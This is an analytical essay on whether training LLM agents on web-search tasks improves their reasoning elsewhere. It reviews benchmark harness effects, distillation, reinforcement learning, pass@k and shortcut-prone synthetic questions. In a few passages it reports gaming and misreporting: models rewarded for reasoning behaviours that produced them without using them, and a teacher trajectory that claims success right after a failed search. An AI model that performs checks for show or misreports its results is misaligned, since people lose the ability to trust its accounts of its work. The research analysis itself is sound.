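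The largest harness effects on record come from a test that involves no searching. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that models must work out without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, keeping only the thoughts it chose to write down as notes. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. As a result, the model had to work out the game again on each turn. When OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output.

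GPT-6 Astra showed an even larger gap in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in a harness adapted to OpenAI's models, which also preserves reasoning and summarises long records. Scores in the standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers requested, but never fell below 96.7% in the adapted harness. The model wasted less of its work in the adapted harness, where its best run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 in the standard one, so extra computation can't explain the higher score.

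In November, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in the adapted harness, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. It scored 70.3% in the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's announcement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The difference of nearly 30 points therefore comes from the software around the model.

We can now repeat the earlier arithmetic with real numbers, although GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are different generations of model rather than one model before and after a known course of training. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% is 92.1 points above GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8%. In the standard harness, the difference is $62.7 - 7.8 = 54.9$ points. OpenAI's change of settings raised the older model's score by 25 points, assuming its gain on the public games carries over to the private ones. That leaves about 12 points for the interaction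 between model and settings. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is right about the gap between the two harnesses, but its headline goes too far, because the newer model also scores far higher under the standard conditions.

OpenAI argues for testing models with the settings its customers use. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. It now publishes scores from both setups. Either setup would work for measuring transfer, as long as the base and trained models are tested in the same one.

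Using the same harness means keeping many details the same. *OpenVLHarness* (2026) lists the prompt, tools and limits, as well as the judge model's prompt and whether a crashed attempt is marked wrong or retried. A base model that crashes more often could lose several points just because crashes are marked wrong.

Even a shared harness may favour the trained model, which has had practice with it. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) tested two trained agents in a plain harness and in one with better tools. Both did better with the better tools, but the agent that had trained with them gained more than the one that had trained only in the plain harness. One remedy is to test every model in several harnesses, as *ProgAgent* (2026) did with untrained and trained models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. Models trained to use tools through programs had higher average pass rates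 than those trained to call tools directly, even when both ran in the harness built for direct calls. That advantage is much harder to attribute to familiarity with the software, because the harness was the one built for the other group.

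## How a strategy learned from search could help with other reasoning

Suppose a search-trained model beats its base model on a science exam when both have the same tools, harness and computation. The most hopeful explanation is that training taught it a better way of working through problems. Many problems in mathematics and science, like BrowseComp questions, require finding the one thing that fits several conditions. A model that has practised on thousands of search questions might therefore get better at using conditions to find and check candidates in other subjects too.

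Some problems that require no searching can be solved by narrowing down candidates. One example is finding the smallest positive whole number that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, remainder 3 when divided by 5, and remainder 2 when divided by 7. A careful solver takes the conditions one at a time. The numbers 8, 23, 38 and so on satisfy the first two. Dividing 8 by 7 leaves 1, so the solver rejects it and tries 23, which leaves 2. No smaller candidate remains, so the answer is 23. The agent that tracked down the *Fate Core* campaign worked in much the same way, but its candidates were game titles.

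### What search training rewards

Splitting a question into parts matters in search because a single query containing six clues rarely returns anything useful. In a physics problem, the same habit lets a model solve for one unknown at a time. Keeping several candidates open stops a search agent from using all its queries on the first plausible name, and stops a model working on a logic puzzle from deciding too early who the liar is. Checking a candidate against every clue is like substituting an answer back into an equation. Backtracking is useful when an agent's last ten queries have found nothing new, and equally useful when a model's algebra gets messier with every line.

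Other search skills are less useful elsewhere. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists three decisions that RL can shape: whether and when to search, how to word the query, and how to use the results in further reasoning. Only the last has a close counterpart in a closed-book exam.

A scheme like WebExplorer's doesn't reward any of these habits directly. GRPO reinforces a habit only if it appears more often in successful attempts than in failed ones. Suppose four of eight attempts check every clue and three of them succeed, while only one of the other four does. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.5. Relative to that average, the checking attempts' scores sum to +1 and the others' to −1, so the update makes checking more likely. It also reinforces anything else the checking attempts have in common, such as a stock phrase in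 their queries, because GRPO doesn't identify which part of an attempt made it succeed.

Training with RL can raise an agent's search scores without encouraging good habits. In *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them*, Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025) took 500 questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B got wrong. They used a language model to compare the attempts and identify four behaviours: verifying information across sources, judging which sources have authority, adapting the search to earlier results, and recovering from errors. After they trained Qwen3-1.7B with RL, its score on WebWalkerQA, a test of finding information within websites, rose from 15.3% to 26.1%, but most of the behaviours became rarer. Error recovery fell from 39.7% of attempts to 11.2%, and weighing the authority of sources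 fell from 18.1% to 9.8%.

A drop in error recovery may just mean that the model made fewer errors. But when Jin and colleagues gave the model extra reward for each behaviour, the behaviours became much more common and the model did worse overall than with ordinary RL. It had apparently learned to produce the behaviours without using them to solve the task.

Results from a larger model are more encouraging. *KARL* (Databricks AI Research, 2026) describes an agent that Databricks, a data-software company, trained from the open model GLM 4.5 Air. Its training tasks were BrowseComp-Plus and TREC-Biogen, which asks for reports that combine findings from biomedical papers. On 87 BrowseComp-Plus questions, the base model, the agent after one round of RL, and the agent after two rounds all found every document they needed in both attempts. Accuracy on these questions still rose from 53% to 71% after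 two rounds, while the average number of searches fell from 91 to 32.

Since all three versions had found the evidence, better searching can't account for the 18 points. The trained agent must have used the evidence better, or kept hold of it better. The second possibility seems important, because in this harness the model has to summarise its own record whenever it grows too long. The *KARL* researchers tested it with a version of the agent that had trained only on BrowseComp-Plus, letting one model search while another wrote the summaries:

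| Model that searches | Base model summarises | Trained model summarises |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 54% |
| Trained model | 46% | 57% |

Replacing only the searcher added 2 points, while replacing only the summariser added 10. Evidently, the agent mostly learned which parts of a long record to keep. That skill could plausibly help with a long derivation, where a model has to remember which cases it has ruled out. But all six benchmarks Databricks used involve searching documents, so they don't show whether it does.

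Learning when to stop could have mixed effects. In some attempts, the trained agent answered before it had confirmed every clue. Stopping early is sensible if three of the five clues already identify the answer, but in a proof, a single unchecked condition can make the whole argument wrong.

### What has to change inside the model

We can state what transfer requires by splitting the model's policy, its rule for choosing what to write next, into two parts:

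$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_{b} \pi_{\text{move}}(b \mid z(s)) \; \pi_{\text{step}}(a \mid b, s)$$

Here $s$ is everything in the model's input so far, $a$ is the next piece of text, and $b$ is a general move, such as checking a candidate or abandoning an approach. $z(s)$ is the model's internal summary of the situation, for example that there is one candidate and two conditions remain untested. Splitting the model into two modules helps to show what could go wrong, although real networks aren't divided this neatly.

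The strategy transfers only if search training improves the choice of moves. If it improves only the steps, for instance by producing better-worded queries, the model gains nothing in mathematics. The summary $z(s)$ must also be similar in both settings. For example, a model that has learned to check candidates whenever new search results arrive will never get that cue in a closed-book exam.

The model must also be able to carry out the strategy in the new subject. Deciding to check an inequality doesn't help a model that can't prove inequalities. And the base model must have had room to improve, which is doubtful for an agent like OpenSeeker-v2 that started from a model already trained to reason.

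Even if all these conditions hold, the same habit may help less without a search engine, though it could still help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right 95% of the time. It solves the whole problem with probability $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. If it checks every step and repairs half of its errors, each step succeeds 97.5% of the time and the probability rises to $0.975^{10} \approx 0.78$. A transferable strategy is attractive because this gain of 18 percentage points requires no new knowledge.

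The size of the gain depends on how many errors the checks catch. A check in a search brings in a document that someone else wrote, but in a closed-book exam the model has to detect its own mistake and may repeat it. If its checks repair only a tenth of the errors, the probability of solving the problem is $0.955^{10} \approx 0.63$, a gain of 3 points. A small loss in performance from specialisation during search-only RL could cancel that gain.

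### How far skills travel between agent tasks

The AllSpark Team's *Iris* (2026), a September report on two search agents with 35 and 397 billion parameters, makes the boldest recent claim. The developers write that their search data helped on tasks they had not targeted, and that search-trained models also helped as teachers. The tasks include BFCL, which tests whether a model calls the right software functions; τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer; and two sets of office tasks, OfficeQA and APEX. The developers used the teachers in on-policy distillation, in which a student model makes its own attempts and learns to match the teacher's token probabilities on them. They conclude that search may be an "atomic capability", useful wherever an agent must act on incomplete information.

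This claim takes up one paragraph of the report's conclusion. The AllSpark Team gives no scores for any of the four benchmarks, no comparison with a base model and no description of the training mix. All four benchmarks also reward general agent skills, so an improvement could come from better-formed tool calls or greater persistence over many turns. The claim is interesting and worth following up, but it is hardly evidence of better reasoning.

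*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, found nearly the opposite. It used RL to train a model on general agent tasks that a language model had generated. The trained model improved substantially on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and on two tests of working with software services, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe. A related model trained with RL only in search and code environments did not improve on these benchmarks. This second model solved 12% of a sample of 50 of the generated tasks at the first attempt, compared with 62% for GPT-5.

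The two DeepSeek models differed in more than their RL tasks, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The result also doesn't strictly contradict the AllSpark Team's claim, since distillation may pass on something that RL does not. But DeepSeek's result deserves more weight because DeepSeek at least describes what it compared.

Jiang and colleagues present a more detailed case for transfer with Harness-1, the document-collecting agent whose harness keeps its records. They used examples from four families of benchmarks for SFT but only one of those families, on company filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), for RL. Harness-1 beat the rival agent Context-1 by an average of 7.9 points of recall on these four families and by 17.0 points on four benchmarks not used in its training. They argue that this lead should have shrunk on unfamiliar benchmarks if the agent had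 only learned habits specific to its training data.

But a lead over a rival depends on the rival too. Context-1's developers also produced the SEC training questions, so it may simply have been harder to beat on familiar ground. One held-out benchmark, LongSealQA, also supplies nearly half of the total held-out lead, and without it the average falls to 11.7 points. Jiang and colleagues' own results allow a comparison with the untrained model, gpt-oss-20b, which is closer to what transfer means:

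| Benchmarks | Lead over Context-1, documents selected | Lead over untrained model, documents selected | Lead over untrained model, documents found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related to training | 7.9 | 51.0 | 36.1 |
| Held out | 17.0 | 42.6 | 7.3 |

The pattern reverses when Harness-1 is compared with the untrained model. It gained more on the benchmarks related to its training than on the held-out ones, but it still gained a great deal on those, so some near transfer took place. On the held-out benchmarks, however, it found only 7.3 points more of the relevant documents than the untrained model did. The improvement that carried over was mainly in selecting documents, as it was on HotpotQA, one of the four held-out benchmarks. This could reflect better judgement about evidence, or just a habit of filling in the list that the task asks for.

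The *KARL* researchers tested their agents on four search tasks that they had left out of training. These cover questions about financial reports, answers that list every matching item in an encyclopedia, technical help with software, and facts scattered through internal company notes. They conclude that training on varied search tasks generalises "substantially better" than training on one. Their averages show a small difference:

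| RL training | Average on the four held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 51.2 |
| BrowseComp-Plus only | 51.3 |
| TREC-Biogen only | 53.3 |
| Both | 53.7 |

Adding the second task to TREC-Biogen raised the average by 0.4 points. The agent trained on both tasks improved on all four held-out tasks, by 1.9 to 3.3 points each, while the agent trained only on TREC-Biogen improved on three and lost 4.4 points on the financial questions. This is a better argument for variety than the change in the average. None of these differences means much alone, because there were just 150 financial questions and 57 about company notes.

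The BrowseComp-Plus row is the most relevant here because WebExplorer and OpenSeeker-v2 trained on questions of that kind. Training on BrowseComp-Plus raised the agent's score on that benchmark from 44.7% to 59.6% but left its average on other search tasks almost unchanged. The agent improved on only one held-out task, the financial one, which also requires some arithmetic. It gained 4.3 points there, but a score near 75% on 150 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the gain may be noise.

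All of these target tasks still require an agent to call tools and read the results, so improvement on them is near transfer, or at most somewhere between near and far. If BrowseComp-style training doesn't reliably help with other kinds of document search, we should be cautious about expecting it to help with closed-book mathematics.

### From mathematics to science

A better example of far transfer starts from mathematics. Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *rStar2-Agent*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model with RL on 42,000 mathematics problems and gave it a Python interpreter. Before RL, they used SFT only to teach it to follow instructions and format its tool calls. They tested the model on other subjects before and after RL:

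| Benchmark | Before RL (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.1 | 60.9 |
| BFCL v3 (tool use) | 63.1 | 60.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.7 | 83.4 |
| Arena-Hard (general chat) | 86.8 | 86.6 |

The 18.8-point gain on GPQA Diamond is far too large to be noise, since Shang and colleagues averaged 16 attempts per question and compared the same model before and after RL. The gain shows that practising one subject with a tool can improve reasoning in another. The model could also use Python on the science questions, so some of the gain may come from better use of the interpreter.

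The agent became better at reasoning about science but not at using tools. Its score on BFCL, a tool-use benchmark, fell by 2.3 points. The abstract describes "strong generalization" to agentic tool use, but Shang and colleagues say later in the paper that tool use showed no improvement.

This result is hard to apply to search agents because the model started out giving short answers. Before RL, it scored 3.3% on AIME 2024 and its answers averaged about 1,000 tokens. By the end of RL, it scored 80.6% and wrote about 8,000 tokens per answer in training. RL had taught it to reason at length, which would help on almost any hard exam. Qwen3-14B, the official reasoning model of the same size in the same family, already scores 79.3% on AIME 2024. A search agent built on a model like that already reasons at length, so search training would have to improve its reasoning in some other way.

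Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar effect from programming. Xiaomi trained the model with RL on many real software problems, where it edits files, runs commands and has to pass tests, and reports that its scores on mathematics and general reasoning also rose. These results make it more believable that agent training can improve reasoning. But they provide little evidence about search in particular, because debugging a program requires chains of exact deduction that finding a games publisher mostly does not.

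Mixed training data can also make transfer hard to judge. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) trained small models on invented tool-use tasks and credits that data with "strong generalization" to mathematics and search. But the training set also included 4,000 examples from a mathematics and search collection. Although they were a small part of the mix, those examples are the most likely source of any gain in mathematics.

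### Reasoning copied from a teacher

A gain in reasoning after search training may come from something other than searching. OpenSeeker-v2 was trained to imitate close to 700,000 steps of a stronger model's work. Even if every search had returned nothing, those steps would still have given it many examples of planning, expressing doubt and checking.

Jin and colleagues' experiments show how much the teacher can matter. Before RL, they trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B on different selections of Gemini 2.5 Flash's trajectories. They then tested every copy on HLE with search:

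| Training before RL | HLE before RL (%) | HLE after RL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Random selection | 5.4 | 7.4 |
| Only correct answers | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| All four good behaviours | 4.6 | 7.8 |
| All four behaviours, only wrong answers | 3.5 | 7.8 |

Search RL alone did not improve the HLE score. When the student was first trained on trajectories from its teacher, Gemini, the same RL nearly doubled the score. The last row is the most striking, because the student learned just as much from trajectories in which Gemini got the answer wrong. So it must have learned a strategy rather than facts, as the learned-strategy explanation would predict. But the strategy came from Gemini, and search RL didn't produce it on its own.

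Several details weaken this result. The random selection did almost as well as the one that Jin and colleagues had filtered for good behaviours, so the four behaviours may not be what helped. The filtered trajectories were also longer, so the student may just have learned to search for longer. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a small Llama model, training on correct answers did best on HLE, at 9.8%, compared with 7.5% for behaviour training before RL and 7.0% for RL alone, though all three scores are low.

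Distilled reasoning more than doubled OpenThinker's AIME scores, but it doesn't help with everything. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on factual questions before and after similar distillation. The number of questions the model declined to answer fell from 2,492 to 76. On the questions that all versions attempted, accuracy rose only from 17.4% to 17.5%.

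This means that, after SFT on search tasks, a gain in closed-book mathematics is what we would expect from copying the teacher, and a gain on factual questions might only show that the student has stopped declining to answer.

The teacher can't account for all of the improvement, though. In each round of *KARL*'s training, the agent wrote its own questions and attempted them, while other companies' models only filtered out bad or duplicate questions. The agent's 18-point improvement on questions where it already had the evidence therefore came from its own practice.

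The KARL researchers also distilled two specialist agents back into the base model. Giving the distilled model several parallel attempts raised its score from 69.1 to 75.3 on the training tasks, but only from 59.4 to 59.6 on the held-out ones. The RL-trained agent continued to improve on both. This suggests that reinforcement learning generalises better than distillation, though the benefit so far is confined to search.

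### Ability that the base model already had

RL may also bring out an ability that the base model had all along. A standard way to look for this is pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a question succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A base model that solves a question 10% of the time will solve it at least once in 16 attempts with probability $1 - 0.9^{16} \approx 0.81$. If RL raises its single-attempt rate to 60%, the benchmark score rises sharply even though the base model could already solve the question. Researchers call this sharpening. If RL had taught the model something new, the trained model should also solve questions that the base model fails no matter how many attempts it gets.

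Tu and colleagues review the evidence from mathematics and programming. In several studies, base models narrowed or closed the gap with RL-trained models when both had the same number of attempts. In others, models trained with long or carefully designed RL found solutions that the base model never reached in repeated attempts. Tu and colleagues warn that their own findings may not carry over to agents.

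Zhai (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, suggests why agents might differ. An agent that can act in several rounds can use what it found in one round to decide what to do in the next, and sampling many short attempts can't replace this. Zhai varied both the number of attempts and the number of rounds. On tasks that required a chain of dependent searches, RL let the agent solve problems its base model could not. On simpler tasks, it only made the agent more reliable. SFT on the same training data, by contrast, reduced the range of chained tasks the agent could solve.

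This is good evidence that RL can teach a search strategy rather than just elicit one the model already had. It also suggests there is less reason to think that agents trained only by imitation, such as OpenSeeker-v2, have learned one. But Zhai's gains appeared on the tasks that depend most on repeated searching. A closed-book exam involves no searching, so what the agent learned about chaining searches may not help there.

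KARL reports similar evidence from TREC-Biogen, where the best of two attempts by its agent after three rounds of RL scored higher than the best of 16 by the base model. That benchmark scores a written report by how many expected points it covers, so an agent that learned to write fuller reports would beat its base model for any number of attempts without solving anything new.

They also found that the trained agent solved, at least once, 37.2% of the BrowseComp-style practice questions that the base model had failed 16 times out of 16. The base model could probably have solved some of these with more attempts, since a model that solves a question 5% of the time will still fail all 16 attempts 44% of the time. The trained agent clearly improved, since it rarely stopped solving questions that the base model could solve every time, but it's less clear how much of the improvement was new ability.

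Some Qwen models improve on mathematics benchmarks after RL even when the reward is random or favours wrong answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) traced most of this improvement to benchmark problems that the models had seen in earlier training. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced consistent gains, so on those problems at least, the models had to learn something from the reward to improve consistently.

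*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) extends this finding to Qwen3-8B, the base model for WebExplorer. Qwen3-8B's accuracy across six benchmarks rose substantially after RL that rewarded incorrect answers, while the accuracy of Llama and OLMo models of similar size stayed low. The researchers attribute the rise to memorised answers, though the effect on memory seemed weaker in Qwen3-8B than in an older Qwen mathematics model.

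Gains of this kind don't all have to come from memory. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a tentative explanation for smaller gains on LiveMathBench, another mathematics benchmark, in which RL either teaches the model the expected answer format or activates an ability it already had but wasn't using.

If almost any RL can raise a Qwen model's score on a familiar mathematics benchmark, search RL could do so too, without the model learning any strategy from searching. For mathematics, a reward for finding the right games publisher is not very different from a random reward. The gain might still be worth having, but a few hundred steps of training that uses less compute might also have produced it. A mathematics gain would be much harder to explain this way if the search agent were built on Llama or OLMo, or if the problems were written after the base model's training ended.

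## How memorised search patterns could produce the same scores

A model could also improve its scores by memorising a search pattern instead of learning a strategy. Synthetic search questions make this easy, because language models write thousands of them using the same method, and the questions tend to share a structure.

### How developers make search questions

To create questions for the first version of OpenSeeker, Du and colleagues picked a web page at random, followed its links to a group of connected pages, and had a language model extract the main entities and the relations between them. They used the first page's main subject as the answer. A model then wrote a question meant to require several steps through this network of facts, and replaced the names with vague descriptions. They discarded any question that a strong model could answer without searching, or couldn't answer even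 when given the relevant facts. *TRACE* (2026) uses a similar method, starting from one document and adding others with related content.

Liu and colleagues let a model do the exploring instead of building an explicit network. They gave it a starting entity from Wikipedia and told it to search and browse until it could write a hard question. In their published example, it started from Brazil's national football team and ended up at the 1976 final of the FA Cup, English football's main knockout competition, in which Southampton beat Manchester United. The question asks in which minute the winning goal came, and the answer is the 83rd. Over up to five rounds, the model then removed clues, made names and dates vaguer, and looked for less familiar descriptions:

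| Link in the chain | First version | After blurring |
|---|---|---|
| A 1950 World Cup match | Its attendance is still a World Cup record | The tournament had no knockout final |
| The referee | The oldest to officiate a World Cup final, and 26 years later chairman of a club that beat Manchester United in an FA Cup final | An official who later guided a Second Division club to victory over a "First Division giant", at the last such match the monarch attended |
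| The goalscorer | Born in an area that joined its present city in 1920, and died at 44 | Rejected by the club he supported as a child, and from a district that joined an old naval base around 1920 |

Across the dataset, blurring cut Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy from 86.6% to 67.1% and raised its average number of tool-calling turns from 7.9 to 9.9.

Each finished question has one short answer that is somewhere on the web, and several true clues that point to it. The clues give categories instead of names and date ranges instead of exact dates. Liu and colleagues also showed their question-writing model three real BrowseComp questions as examples, so their agent practised on imitations of its main test. For OpenSeeker-v2, Du and colleagues collected more pages around each starting point and dropped trajectories with few tool calls. Their agent therefore trained on many long searches but on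 no questions that a quick search could settle.

### How a model could learn a routine

Suppose a model is given the blurred FA Cup question after training on thousands like it. It numbers the clues, guesses what kind of thing they describe (a football match), and searches for the most distinctive clue. It lists the matches that come up and checks each against the clues in order. If none fits, it rewords the query and searches again. This routine could answer the FA Cup question and many BrowseComp questions, even if the model could not work out how to approach a different kind of question.

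SFT could teach such a routine because it makes the student more likely to produce each word of the teacher's attempts. In the *Fate Core* attempt, the teacher begins by listing the clues. If most of WebExplorer's 13,000 training attempts begin that way, the student will too, whether or not a list helps. After the search for the founder's birthday fails, the teacher's next thought begins "Perfect! I found the crucial information." From examples like this, the student may learn to imitate a check without carrying one out.

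RL doesn't automatically correct this. If every practice question hides an entity behind clues, an agent never loses reward for assuming the next question does too.

Models differ in how readily they stop searching. *AgentHop* (2026) tested 19 models on questions about networks of scientific citations. When a question depended on a single paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex answered immediately after reaching it 47% of the time. Five models from Google, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax kept reading in 61% to 89% of cases. Training on long searches could produce the habit of reading on, but the test doesn't show what caused it.

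### What the routine could do on HLE

On HLE, a memorised search routine could find answers that are already published, and persistence would also help. The question about the hummingbird's tail describes a bone by several attributes, much as a BrowseComp question describes a person.

The routine could not produce a new calculation or proof. For HLE's question about a random process on graphs, an agent could list candidate classes of graphs, but more searching won't show which one is right if no web page gives the answer.

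If an agent has only memorised a search routine, its scores should therefore rise on questions it can look up and barely change on the rest.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reviewed 144 text-only HLE physics questions with exact answers and removed 45 that didn't need multi-step physical reasoning, such as factual-recall questions. The removed share, about 31%, is a rough guide to how many physics questions might be open to look-up. If the same share of the whole exam were open to look-up, WebExplorer's 1.3-point gain from RL would require an improvement of only about 4 points on those questions and none on the rest. WebSailor-V2's 6.7-point gain would require an improvement of about 21 points on them. The true share may be quite different, since other subjects probably contain more factual questions and not every recalled fact is easy to find online.

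The researchers also found wrong or unphysical reference answers for 16 of the 99 remaining questions. Errors like these could hide an improvement in derivation, because the grader would mark a correct solution wrong.

The published results for WebExplorer and OpenSeeker-v2 can't test the prediction because they give only one HLE score per model. Scores by subject might not be enough either, because *Superminds Test* (2026) gives the hummingbird question as an example of HLE mathematics. Someone would have to sort the questions by what it takes to answer them.

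If a model improves most on questions where a search engine can supply the facts, it may have memorised a routine, but a better general strategy could also produce that pattern. A clear gain on derivations would be more informative, because the routine alone can't explain it.

### Shortcuts in the training questions

A question built from a long chain of facts may still have a short route to its answer. Since 1950, only three clubs from the Second Division, then the level below the top, have won the FA Cup: Sunderland in 1973, Southampton in 1976 and West Ham in 1980. A model can look up those three matches and ignore the clues about the World Cup, the referee and the goalscorer's childhood. The clue about the monarch may even be enough to identify the right match.

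Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORT-Searcher*, put this idea into mathematical form. Let $C$ be the set of clues in a question and $y^*$ its answer. For any subset $P$ of the clues, $\text{Ans}(P)$ is the set of candidates that satisfy all of them. The shortest route to the answer then takes

$$Q^* = \min_{P \subseteq C,\ \text{Ans}(P)=\{y^*\}} Q(P)$$

searches, where $Q(P)$ is the smallest number that can find evidence for every clue in $P$. The agent may use only search terms that appear in the question or in earlier results. Adding a clue can never make this route longer, because any subset that identified the answer before still does. A larger network of facts therefore doesn't guarantee a harder question.

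Deng and colleagues identify four kinds of shortcut:

| Shortcut | Example |
|---|---|
| One source covers several clues | A question describes a Pacific holding company with roots in Apia, Samoa. The first search returns a snippet that names Grey Investment Group and matches several clues. |
| One clue is nearly enough | Four clues describe a year. The agent searches only for the one about early colour television and finds 1951. |
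| The question contains a searchable phrase | A question about a union leader includes the words "want to work, not protest". The agent searches for them and finds Jack Munro. |
| The model already knows the answer | The clues lead through Caesar and a naval battle to a queen. The model proposes Cleopatra before it searches. |

To measure these shortcuts, Deng and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model, on 200 questions from each of several datasets. They recorded when the right answer first appeared, either in a search result or in the model's own text. On OpenSeeker's questions, successful attempts averaged 50.2 searches, but the answer first appeared after an average of 2.5 rounds. One round can include several searches, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but much of the searching probably came after the answer had appeared. With a weaker model, the answer first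 appeared later, at round 9.3 on average, in attempts that averaged 84.7 searches.

Those later searches may still be useful, because an agent can see the right name without recognising it, and checking the name against the other clues is a good habit to imitate. But such attempts provide little practice in finding answers that are hard to reach. OpenSeeker-v2's rule of dropping short trajectories wouldn't remove them, because they are long.

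Deng and colleagues' recipe, FORT, is designed to block all four shortcuts. It starts from obscure entities, takes facts from different kinds of sources, and combines them into clues that no single page is likely to state, such as that two artists performed at the same venue. A strong search agent then tries to solve each draft question, and the system revises any that the agent solves too easily. One draft about a film mentioned an aviation incident in which the Soviet Union shot something down. The revised version said only that "a certain country during the Cold War" had done so.

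To test whether this improves training, Deng and colleagues built four sets of 3,000 trajectories and used each to fine-tune the same model:

| Source of the questions | Average searches | Round in which the answer first appears | BrowseComp after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open datasets | 30 | 4.3 | 55.7 |
| Open datasets | 65 | 7.6 | 59.7 |
| Open datasets | 100 | 10.7 | 60.7 |
| FORT | 100 | 18.9 | 63.9 |

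In the last two rows, the attempts were equally long, but the model learned more from the questions whose answers appeared later. The difference is a modest 3.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9 points if we treat the two scores as independent, and FORT's questions may differ in other ways too. A second experiment is more convincing. When Deng and colleagues removed six of FORT's protections, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting data scored 54.9% on BrowseComp instead of 61.9%.

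The finished FORT-Searcher agents improved unevenly. The smallest agent's score rose from 53.2% to 74.4% on BrowseComp but only from 53.3% to 57.9% on WideSearch, which asks for many items arranged in a table. Memorising a routine for identifying one hidden entity would produce this pattern. The test conditions might also explain it, since agents could clear their records and start again on BrowseComp but not on WideSearch. All four benchmarks involve search, so they don't show whether the better questions also improved closed-book reasoning.

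In *Dr. Free*, Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026) used two base models to reproduce Dr. Zero, a system in which one model writes search questions and another learns to answer them. The question writer produced more than 80% of its supposedly multi-step questions without searching. For most questions, the answer was already in the passage the writer had started from. Dr. Zero rewards the writer for questions that are difficult for the other model, but a difficult question can still depend on a single passage.

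Qian and colleagues instead rewarded the writer only when the full set of passages made the answer more probable than any shortcut did, including using one passage alone or none. Average accuracy on multi-step questions rose by 1.7 to 9.5 points across five base models. This is good evidence that shortcuts weaken search training, but they too measured only question answering with search.

*PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Selvam and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that the form of a question shapes what an agent learns. The study used RL to train small models to search articles about fictional people, and varied the type of question. Some questions described a person by their attributes, as BrowseComp does. Rare attributes matched the right article so well that the agents learned to use the whole question as a single query. They stopped splitting questions into parts, and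 this training hurt their performance on real search tasks. Training on questions that compared two people helped mainly with real comparison questions.

### Does SFT memorise while RL generalises?

Kabra and colleagues' agents learned their shortcut through RL, which doesn't fit the popular view that models memorise under supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and generalise under RL. The slogan for that view comes from the title of a paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. In one of their tasks, a Llama model with 11 billion parameters had to combine the values of four playing cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In another task, the model followed directions through a city, using compass points in training and left and right in the test. The prompt always stated the current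 rule.

| Task with the changed rule | Starting model (%) | After SFT (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Navigation, per step | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |

Later work traces much of the difference between RL and SFT to the training data. So even if the original result applied to search, we would have less reason to expect WebExplorer's RL stage to teach a strategy, or to suspect that OpenSeeker-v2, which used SFT alone, memorised search patterns.

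In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), Lin, Sang and colleagues repeated the card experiment and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained a Qwen model by SFT to answer with the words "up", "down", "left" and "right". It solved 98% of ordinary puzzles but none when the prompt told it to use numbers or letters instead. When the prompt asked for numbers but the game accepted only the old words, the model succeeded 93% of the time. It could still solve the puzzle but was ignoring the instruction on how to answer, which had never changed during training.

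To fix this, Lin and colleagues renamed the four moves at random in every training example. Success with unfamiliar names rose from zero to between 84% and 92%. When they also included worked reasoning in the examples, success reached at least 97%, compared with 55% to 76% for RL. However, this SFT result depended partly on RL, because the worked reasoning came from another model that they had first trained on the same tasks with RL.

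*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about the amount of data. Hou and colleagues trained models on mathematics and tested them on other kinds of reasoning. RL raised one model's average on these other tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem did worse, but RL had learned from eight attempts at each problem. When SFT used as many attempts as RL, about 138,000 including wrong ones, it generalised about as well. The best mixture of attempts did better than RL, though 90% of it came from a model already trained with RL.

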